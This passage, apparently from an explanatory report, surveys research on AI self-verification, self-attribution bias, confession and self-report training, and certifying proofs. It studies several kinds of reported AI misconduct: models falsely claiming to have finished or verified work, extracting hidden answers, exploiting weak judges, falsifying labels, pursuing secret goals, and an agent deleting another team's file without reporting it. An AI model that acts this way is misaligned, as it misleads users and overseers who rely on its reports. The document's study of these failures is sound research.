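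The smaller model's gain may look better than it is. A score of 17% is very low for grade-school maths, and Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some repairs may have fixed the format rather than the reasoning.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ with five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep their answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and pressure to switch turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

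A review can also change nothing. OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers out of 1,319 on GSM8K both before and after its review. The system kept each readable answer unless the review explicitly called for a change, and none did. The model explicitly approved 869 answers, so at least 336 of the approved answers (39%) were wrong.

Zhang then tested whether a system could tell in advance which answers to revise. A small classifier, or gate, decided using signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the format was right. For Qwen 2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while the gate raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but the gate left it at 56%. Zhang also had a system choose between the gate, always revising and never revising for each model and benchmark. Its choice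 left accuracy below the starting level in 10 of the 82 cases.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the test questions were separate from the gate's training data. A gate also needs training questions with known answers, so the decision to trust a revision depends on information from outside the model.

### Repeating the review

Samanta and colleagues had eight open-weight models answer 540 questions in maths, science and common sense, then review and revise their answers for up to ten rounds. On the first review, the models flagged 55% of wrong answers and accepted 89% of right ones. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 15% of its wrong answers, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B flagged 88%.

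In later rounds, the models flagged more of the remaining wrong answers but accepted far fewer of the right ones. Their verdicts were still correct 70–87% of the time because most of the answers left were wrong. The loop probably causes part of the decline. An answer leaves once the model approves it, so later rounds concentrate on the questions where the model's judgement is least reliable. If the model produces a right answer to one of these questions, it may well reject it and write a worse one.

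Each new attempt also gives the model another chance to approve a wrong answer. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and its review misses one wrong answer in five. If the misses were independent, it would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of approving at least one of ten wrong attempts. An approval on the first attempt is therefore better evidence that the answer is correct than an approval on the tenth.

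The loop corrected more answers than it made wrong. It corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. By the formula above, a model with those rates would lose accuracy if more than about 73% of its first answers were right.

Samanta and colleagues got better results when they passed the critique to the revision stage instead of discarding it, and had the model answer its checking questions without seeing its original solution. Accuracy then rose by 22 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 16 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. For the other six models, the change was between −0.4 and +3.9 points. The set-up may have inflated the two large gains. GPT-OSS models normally reason privately before they answer, but the researchers left that reasoning blank when the models wrote their solutions, so the review may have let them do reasoning they would normally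 have done first.

### Self-attribution bias

A chatbot usually reviews its own answer in the same conversation where it wrote the answer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this makes models more lenient. They define the bias as a model's tendency to judge work more favourably when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

Their main test of accuracy used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in software projects. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received the relevant files and wrote patches, or pieces of code meant to fix the problems. The projects' own tests determined whether a patch worked. Each model then rated how likely its patch was to be correct, on a ten-point scale, in one of three positions:

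- In a fresh context, the patch appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, with no sign of who wrote it.
- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it within a single reply.
- In a later turn, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. The ratings therefore put a working patch and a broken one in the wrong order in about 1 of every 100 pairs in a fresh context and 11 of every 100 in the same turn. Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the bias was strongest where a user most needs a warning. Khullar and colleagues report these AUROC scores with a plot of GPT-5's patches and do not present them as an average of the ten models. The fresh-context score is also unusually high. Gemma's stated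 confidence on quiz questions, for example, reached only 0.74.

The patch's position in the conversation does not by itself explain the drop. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 whether it rated them in the same turn or a later one. Across the models, the bias was strongest when the rater was the actual author. A developer who tested a reviewer only on code it had not written could therefore miss the problem.

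Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. In a comparison using insecure patches, such statements usually changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. In safety tests, Khullar and colleagues found that models often rated risky actions as safer when those actions appeared in the conversation as the model's own. The researchers did not test long working sessions, where a model may make hundreds of decisions before anyone asks it to review them.

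### Bias or uncertainty

Earlier studies reported a related problem called self-preference bias, in which a model comparing its own answer with another model's tends to choose its own. A common measure of this bias is how often the model chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. But a model that can't tell the two answers apart and picks at random would choose its own half the time, and this measure would count those choices as bias.

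Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control in which they replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and had the judge vote again. If the judge favours itself, its own bad answer should get more votes than the replacement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of its vote on average, and other models' wrong answers about 42%. The 23-point difference looks like real bias. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 36%, and other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same.

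Roytburg and colleagues describe the best-known figure from this reanalysis, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they write that results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which suggests that most of it is real. In the introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of it to the judge's uncertainty, which suggests the opposite.

The main results table supports the introduction. Without its four rows on news summaries, the average relative drop across the other 50 rows is about 89.6%. This figure is not strictly a share, because some drops exceed 100% where the judge favoured its own bad answers less than other models' bad answers. In those 50 rows, judges gave an average of about 39% of the vote to their own worse answers, only about 5 points more than the control. Roughly half of the results in the full table still show a statistically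 significant bias, and larger models tend to show more of it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found something similar with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove the influence of writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then score every set without being told which model had chosen it. Seven models gave their own sets higher scores on average. The overall preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and how strictly each model scored, and excluded two models whose scores barely varied.

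In that experiment, all ten judges gave higher scores when the prompt called a set "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to another model. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually chosen the set. This conflicts less with the results of Khullar and colleagues than it seems to, because they treat differences of up to half a point on a longer scale as small. Judging story ingredients is also more a matter of taste than judging whether a patch works, so a label may influence the score more.

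The reanalysis of self-preference is compatible with the finding of self-attribution bias because the two studies make different comparisons. Roytburg and colleagues compare a model's answers with other models' answers, and no conversation presents any answer as the judge's own. Khullar and colleagues have the same model rate the same patch and change only how the conversation presents it. The difficulty of judging the patch is therefore constant and cannot alone explain why the ratings get worse. A model may show little favouritism towards its own answers in a fresh context and still be too lenient towards something it has just written.

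A wrong approval is just as bad for the user whether it results from uncertainty or bias, but the remedy depends on the cause. Moving the answer to a new conversation can reduce self-attribution bias, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

### What makes a review more reliable

The easiest improvement is to have the model review its answer in a new conversation, which requires only pasting in a copy of the answer. This is not enough by itself, since Gemma approved most of its wrong quiz answers even though it gave its verdict in a separate step. Samanta and colleagues separated the review further by having models answer checking questions without seeing the original solution. The models then flagged 59% of wrong answers, up from 55%, and accepted as many right answers as before.

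A different model can help more. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to social science. They compared models checking their own answers, answers from the same family of models and answers from other families. Their measure of success, verifier gain, is

share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

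The better check in the earlier 1,000-answer example had a gain of 7.6 points, compared with about 6 for Gemma's approval of its own quiz answers.

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when models checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked those of another model in the same family, and most when they checked those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. They were more likely than weaker models to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, checkers approved more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

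Strong reasoning models may gain little from reviewing themselves because they already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. These phrases do not prove that the models actually checked their work.

The benefit of a second model also depends on the task. Gains were largest on maths and logic puzzles and smaller on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, but checking the year a bridge opened takes about the same knowledge as answering the question.

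Outside tools can provide information that neither model has. To measure how much a reliable verdict would help, Samanta and colleagues gave their loop access to the answer key. The models were told only whether an answer was wrong, and still had to find and fix the error themselves. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points, depending on the model. The gain is partly due to the format, since half of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and a model repeatedly told it is wrong can work through the options. Answer keys are rarely available outside experiments, but a calculator, a database search or a set of software tests can check some answers.

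Developers can also train a model to judge its own errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this for maths with three small versions of Qwen 2.5. The model solved each problem eight times, and a program marked the solutions against the answer key. The model then judged a balanced selection of its right and wrong solutions and earned a reward for each correct verdict. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the same models only to solve problems. They then had the models judge solutions written by a different model, a harder test of whether the skill carries over:

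| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped the smallest model a great deal, but for the largest it was barely better than training to solve. Unexpectedly, the 7B model trained only to judge also solved 38.4% of problems across six maths benchmarks, almost as many as the copy trained to solve them (38.9%), and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

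Even after this training, about 30% of the 7B model's verdicts were wrong. Chen and colleagues also left out problems that the model got wrong on all eight attempts, because they considered those problems too hard to be useful. The model therefore got no practice at rejecting the mistakes it makes every time.

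## Training models to report their own failures

A model can recognise a fault in its answer and still present the answer as sound. Training it to judge solutions, as Chen and colleagues did, would not be enough to fix this, because the model also has to report the faults it finds. Two methods from late 2025 train models to disclose their failures when asked.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons privately before it answers. A confession is a report on an answer, separate from the answer itself:

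1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the software around the model and not from the user, asks for a report.
3. The model lists the instructions, constraints and objectives that its answer should have met, including unstated ones.
4. It gives a verdict on each, with reasons.
5. It lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
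6. During training, a second model scores the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the verdicts are and how well it covers the uncertainties.

The report's score depends only on honesty and never affects the reward for the answer. A model that admits to breaking an instruction therefore earns a higher reward for the report and loses nothing on the answer. OpenAI separates the two because, it argues, ordinary training combines many goals in one reward, including correctness, helpfulness and user preferences, and a model can sometimes raise that reward by appearing more successful than it was. Rewarding guesses over "I don't know" has a similar effect.

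In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put a number in brackets after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the published English text, the first three sentences are labeled 12, 18 and 12 but have 11, 19 and 20 words. In its confession, the model listed the sentence lengths as an objective, marked it as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

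The confession is much closer to a certificate than ChatGPT's "yes" in Mata. It sets out its standard line by line and gives reasons a reader can check, although no one is accountable for it. But the example is easy, since the model had already written in its reasoning that the counts might be wrong.

The model that scores the reports usually has no answer key. If OpenAI knew for certain that an answer had broken an instruction, it could penalise the answer directly and would not need a confession. The method therefore assumes that a truthful report backed by evidence is easier to write than a false one that the scoring model would accept.

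OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. Admitting the exploit was apparently an easier way to score well than exploiting the judge again in the confession. OpenAI did not repeat the run without confession training, so how much that training improved the confessions is unclear.

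### What the confessions missed

OpenAI reports that the probability of a "false negative" was only 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. A false negative here is a case in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied and had nothing to confess, so it is not the chance that a failure goes unreported. That chance depends on how often the model fails. The failure rates in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the model never confesses to a fault that isn't there:

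| Answers that break an instruction | Failures without a confession, as a share of all answers | Share of failures confessed | Faulty share of answers with a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 78% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 91% | 8.1% |

A model that failed in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would also have a false negative rate of 4.4%. A rate that low is impressive only if the model failed often, which is plausible in tests designed to make it fail. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, where failures are probably rarer and of a different kind.

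The cause of the misses matters more for certification than their number. OpenAI found that almost all of them occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring for anyone worried about deliberate deception, but not for a user who wants to know whether an answer is right. A model that has learned the wrong year for the opening of the small-town bridge would list "give the correct year" as an objective and honestly mark it as met. The judge might well agree, since it doesn't have the correct answer either. Honesty training can make a model report the errors it can detect, but it doesn't give the model the knowledge to detect the others.

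It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. Even before the training, GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well when asked to, and its omissions looked like confusion rather than concealment. OpenAI's tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answers, but they did not clearly pressure it to lie in its reports. The training may mainly have made the reports more thorough.

Thoroughness also helps users, perhaps even more than honesty does, because a model that checks its answer more carefully may find an error it had missed. But a longer list of possible faults can contain more false alarms. On some of OpenAI's tests, the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

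### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a model that did have a reason to lie. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers a high-school question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Half of the first answers were deliberately wrong. The training covered both replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as admit them.

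The researchers then gave the model an open task and a second one that they told it to keep secret. For example, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, even though that airline's flights cost far more. In another case, it had to tutor a user while getting the user to reveal an email address. Afterwards, the researchers questioned the model about its goals.

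Without the training, GPT-4.1 never reported having a hidden goal. With it, the model almost always did, and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of the control cases, which had no hidden goal. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals the model reported with the share of its reports that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

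These results are striking for so little training on such simple questions, but they concern a different problem from accuracy. The model's instructions contained the secret, so the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues also counted an admission as correct if the model had a hidden goal, whether or not it had achieved that goal. The training did not significantly change how often the model completed its secret tasks.

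The form of the questions also mattered. The researchers got the best results by starting with a choice between two statements and asking open questions later. When they skipped that choice and asked more directly what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about harm also worked less well than questions about hidden goals, partly because some of the goals, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

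GPT-4.1 already admitted its wrong answers to these simple questions before any training. Training only on the admissions, not the deliberate mistakes, had almost no effect on the tests with secret tasks. One explanation is that a model learns little about honesty from situations where it is already honest. If so, a provider would need to find out when its model lies before it could train the model not to, and lies that nobody has noticed would be the hardest to include in the training.

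### Whether the habit lasts

A model that has learned to admit its failures may go through more training before users see it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to this habit when later training rewards only success. The researchers started with a version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, that had learned to report failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle. The puzzle is to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The researchers then trained the model to solve more puzzles, with no reward for admitting failure, and repeated this training 20 times with different random choices.

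The 20 resulting models performed similarly on the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, slightly below the starting model's 68%, and half of the models ended above that starting level. The later training therefore made the share of failures admitted very hard to predict, but did not steadily reduce it.

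Very small changes could cause such differences. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up each batch of training examples, which in theory makes no difference but in practice alters the rounding of numbers. Across six such versions, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Inserting a paragraph break made the model's admissions more consistent, because a paragraph break came before the admission in its training examples. Telling the model that a checker had found its attempt wrong did not have this effect. This suggests that an admission can depend partly on layout, and that its absence is weak evidence that the model thinks it succeeded.

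Larger models also varied in how often they falsely presented failures as successes, although their ability to solve the puzzles varied more too. Among 19 versions of a 7B model, the rate ranged from 2% to 59% of failures.

Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts reduced the variation, but made the small models somewhat worse at solving problems. Training the behaviour directly may also help. In a separate test, models used the phrase "Thanks for the question" in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers when training did not specify when to use it. When training tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models ended up using it perfectly. Confessions that a provider continues to reward may therefore be more stable than the admissions in this experiment. The provider would still have to measure them again for each new version, since versions with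 similar accuracy may differ in how honestly they report failures.

### False claims of finished work

Reports of failure matter more when a model works as an agent that takes actions, such as editing files or running programs. Its final message often serves as a certification of its own work, such as a statement that a program passes its tests. Users may rely on that message because checking every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

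Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, which published the results, the model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and 10% for the earlier GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour.

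The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later flagship model, is mixed. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates from these replies that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents finished work about 30% less often. In simulated coding work inside the company, however, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took serious actions that a user would object to. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, it changed a research draft to state that an equation had been "computed and verified", although OpenAI's monitoring system concluded that the model knew this was untrue. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the program had inserted the expected answer.

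METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A correct answer obtained this way would pass a check, so a user would need an honest report from the model to learn that it had not solved the problem.

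Simply asking models to report their own failures is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models questioned about their attempts to cheat admitted them only some of the time, and called them wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even models that admitted what they had done often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A model can therefore describe its actions accurately but misjudge them, so its description may be more useful to a user than its judgment.

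In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported its failures much more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol made misleading claims about its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke false reports and left out its usual instructions against them, so the results show an improvement but don't measure how often either model misleads users in practice.

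Apollo tested Astra with a different task, in which models labelled data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But when asked about the labels afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

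In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of models from several companies. Each model faced 25 scenarios in which it could game the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures compare companies at one point in time, so they do not show whether cheating has declined. They also measure cheating, which is related to false reporting but distinct from it. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

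## Outputs that carry evidence a separate checker can test

A model's report of its own failures helps only if the model detects them and reports them truthfully. If an answer comes with a witness, meaning evidence that it is correct, a separate checker can confirm the answer without relying on the model to do either. Computer scientists were writing programs that supply witnesses long before chatbots existed, and the method also works for some outputs of generative models, mainly mathematics and code.

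### Certifying algorithms

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user usually can't tell whether y is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that also return a witness w. A checker reads x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is the correct output for x.

Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is prime and is told that it is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. By itself, this answer is no easier to assess than ChatGPT's "yes" in Mata. If it comes with the witness 83 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the product is 8,051, regardless of how the factors were found. Here x is 8,051, y is "composite" and w is the pair of factors.

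The checker will reject a correct answer if the witness offered for it is wrong. If the factors offered for 8,051 were 81 and 99, their product would be 8,019, and the checker would reject the answer even though 8,051 is composite. But as long as the checker works, it will never approve a wrong answer. In the earlier formula, this is a catch rate of 100%, so the share of approved answers that are wrong is zero however often the writer errs.

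The opposite answer may need a different kind of witness. Failing to find factors of a number does not prove that it is prime. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that amounts to seating people at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. The witness for a yes is a seating plan, and the witness for a no is a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Cal and Cal with Ann. People around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The user needs to understand why such a ring rules out a seating plan, but doesn't need to know that every impossible case contains one.

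The user has to trust the checker instead of the writer. This is usually better, because the checker tends to be much simpler, and experts can sometimes prove that it works. Mehlhorn notes in his slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that a developer could keep the program secret and publish only the checker. This suits commercial AI models, since a user can check an answer by multiplying 83 by 97 without knowing anything about the model.

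McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but also of many problems that had none. They proved that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can supply a weak kind of witness, but nobody has such a proof for a language model. Many questions, such as what year the small-town bridge opened, also have no witness that a program could compute from the question alone.

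### Self-proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum propose training a model to produce evidence for its own answers. Their self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed checking program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The proof may take several rounds of questions and replies, an exchange that computer scientists call an interactive proof. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, the verifier checks each answer when the model gives it, not only during training.

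Amit and colleagues tried the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and a suitable witness is the pair −1 and 3, because

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6

The witness is a sum of multiples of 84 and 30 that equals 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the sum and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. A model that wrongly answered 3 could not produce a valid witness, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

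A self-proving model comes with two guarantees of very different strength. The weaker one is an average. On questions like those in its training, the model will usually give a right answer and prove it, but it may do worse on unfamiliar questions. The stronger guarantee, called soundness, covers every single output. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives the standard definition, which says that for every false claim and every possible prover,

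probability that the verifier accepts ≤ δ

The probability comes from the verifier's random choices, not from the choice of question, so the limit applies to each individual answer, even if the model is badly trained or deceptive. A calibrated "90% sure" is much weaker because it only describes how often a group of answers is right. In the example with 84 and 30, the check involves no randomness and δ is zero.

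When δ is above zero, repeated attempts can raise the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. If δ is 1% and the model can try again after each rejection, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds could be up to 63%. A designer can reduce this risk by having the verifier repeat its random checks. Requiring the model to pass three independent rounds would cut the limit for each attempt to one in a million.

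Soundness does not guarantee that the model will be useful, because a model that never proved anything would be sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on verifiers that people design by hand. Writing a verifier is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a correct legal brief.

A "proof of inference" certifies that a particular model produced a particular output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that could let customers detect whether a middleman had substituted a cheaper model or altered the text. Such a proof could help settle who is responsible for an answer, but it would not show that the answer is correct, because a hallucination from the right model would also have a valid proof.

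### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematical proofs are the most successful kind of checkable evidence that language models write. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is computer code that spells out every logical step. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucinations do little harm here, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

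Retrying is much safer when the reviewer is a kernel rather than a model, because a correct kernel rejects every invalid proof. The kernel could still have a bug, and a model that makes millions of attempts might find it. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now raise this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs.

One of the largest examples is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. About two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents run by Anthropic took 11 days to translate a simplified version of the repaired proof into Lean. This was the first time a computer had checked a complete proof of the theorem, though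 the mathematics was not new.

The agents wrote 13 million lines, and about 7% of the substantial ones came from failed early attempts in which they lost track of the project. These failures don't affect whether the theorem is proved, because Lean checked the whole chain of reasoning. In an ordinary document, they would be a reason to distrust the rest.

Two small checks remained. Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof, so a careless or dishonest writer could assume the conclusion by adding it as an axiom. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude could also have proved a slightly different theorem, but a program called a comparator confirmed that the statement Claude proved matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case for this kind of checking because the claim takes one line and mathematicians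 had already agreed on how to write it in Lean.

### Tests and proofs for software

The usual evidence for code is a set of tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing shows only that the program gave the expected results for those inputs. A function that should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second will pass a test with 3 and 7. If a model writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

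A formal proof can cover every input at once, but until recently it took too much expert work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. They started from tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes in open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The procedure had four steps:

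1. Take an existing test, which runs part of a library on one input after another.
2. Turn it into a formal statement that the compiled program will exit normally on any input below a certain size.
3. Have Claude write a proof of the statement, after repairing the code if it contains a bug.
4. Have the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, check the proof.

Claude wrote proofs for 123 libraries, which Smith (2026) puts at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). This is good evidence that the proofs set stricter requirements for the code than the tests did.

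EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 entry points, the places where a test enters a library, and inputs under 64 MB. The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers build into the code), but not other bugs. An image library that turned every photo upside down could satisfy such a proof, so it would be badly wrong to say that Claude proved 123 libraries correct.

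The proofs also assume a simplified computer that does one thing at a time and uses RISC-V, a processor design that most users don't have. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that the x86 design is much more widely used but harder to model. The same library compiled for x86 consists of different machine instructions, so the RISC-V proof doesn't apply to it. Where Claude repaired a library before proving it safe, the proof covers only the repaired version.

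Bugs can survive in code that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes the results of a test described on kirancodes.me. The test examined lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

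Google's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's code, such as that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. Although nobody has to read the proofs, a person would still have to review the lines they rest on, because the kernel can't check whether those accurately describe the real processor and the protection that Signal's users want.

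### The specification gap

A checked proof certifies that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, in which a model was given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.) The model translated the claim into Lean but specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a user who saw only "verified" would conclude that 51 was correct.

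Such mistranslations are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Assuming Lean accepted all the faithful ones, about a third of those it accepted did not match the original. In another study they cite, language models checking software specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain from the view that specifications need experts, but their example is easy to check by hand.

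A description of a program can go wrong in the same way. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which had little connection to Etcd's code but passed every check. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent whose reward depends on finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. This is the same problem as gaming tests, but it can be harder to spot because the proof is valid.

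Human review doesn't reliably catch wrong specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which models write programs and prove them correct in Lean. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. The count is arguable because some task descriptions allow more than one defensible reading, and in those cases no checker can determine which one the user had in mind.

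Keles therefore wants people to name the properties proved about a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified". A proof gives a certificate excellent evidence, but whoever writes the statement to be proved still sets the standard. Keles also expects the method to work better for a database than for a user interface, where correctness depends partly on taste.

### Citations as evidence

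Answers to most everyday questions can't be formally proved, so the best available evidence is a source. A model that says a bridge opened in 1931 can link to a page about it. The link might lead nowhere, like the citation of Varghese, or it might lead to a real page about the bridge that doesn't say when it opened or gives the year as 1934.

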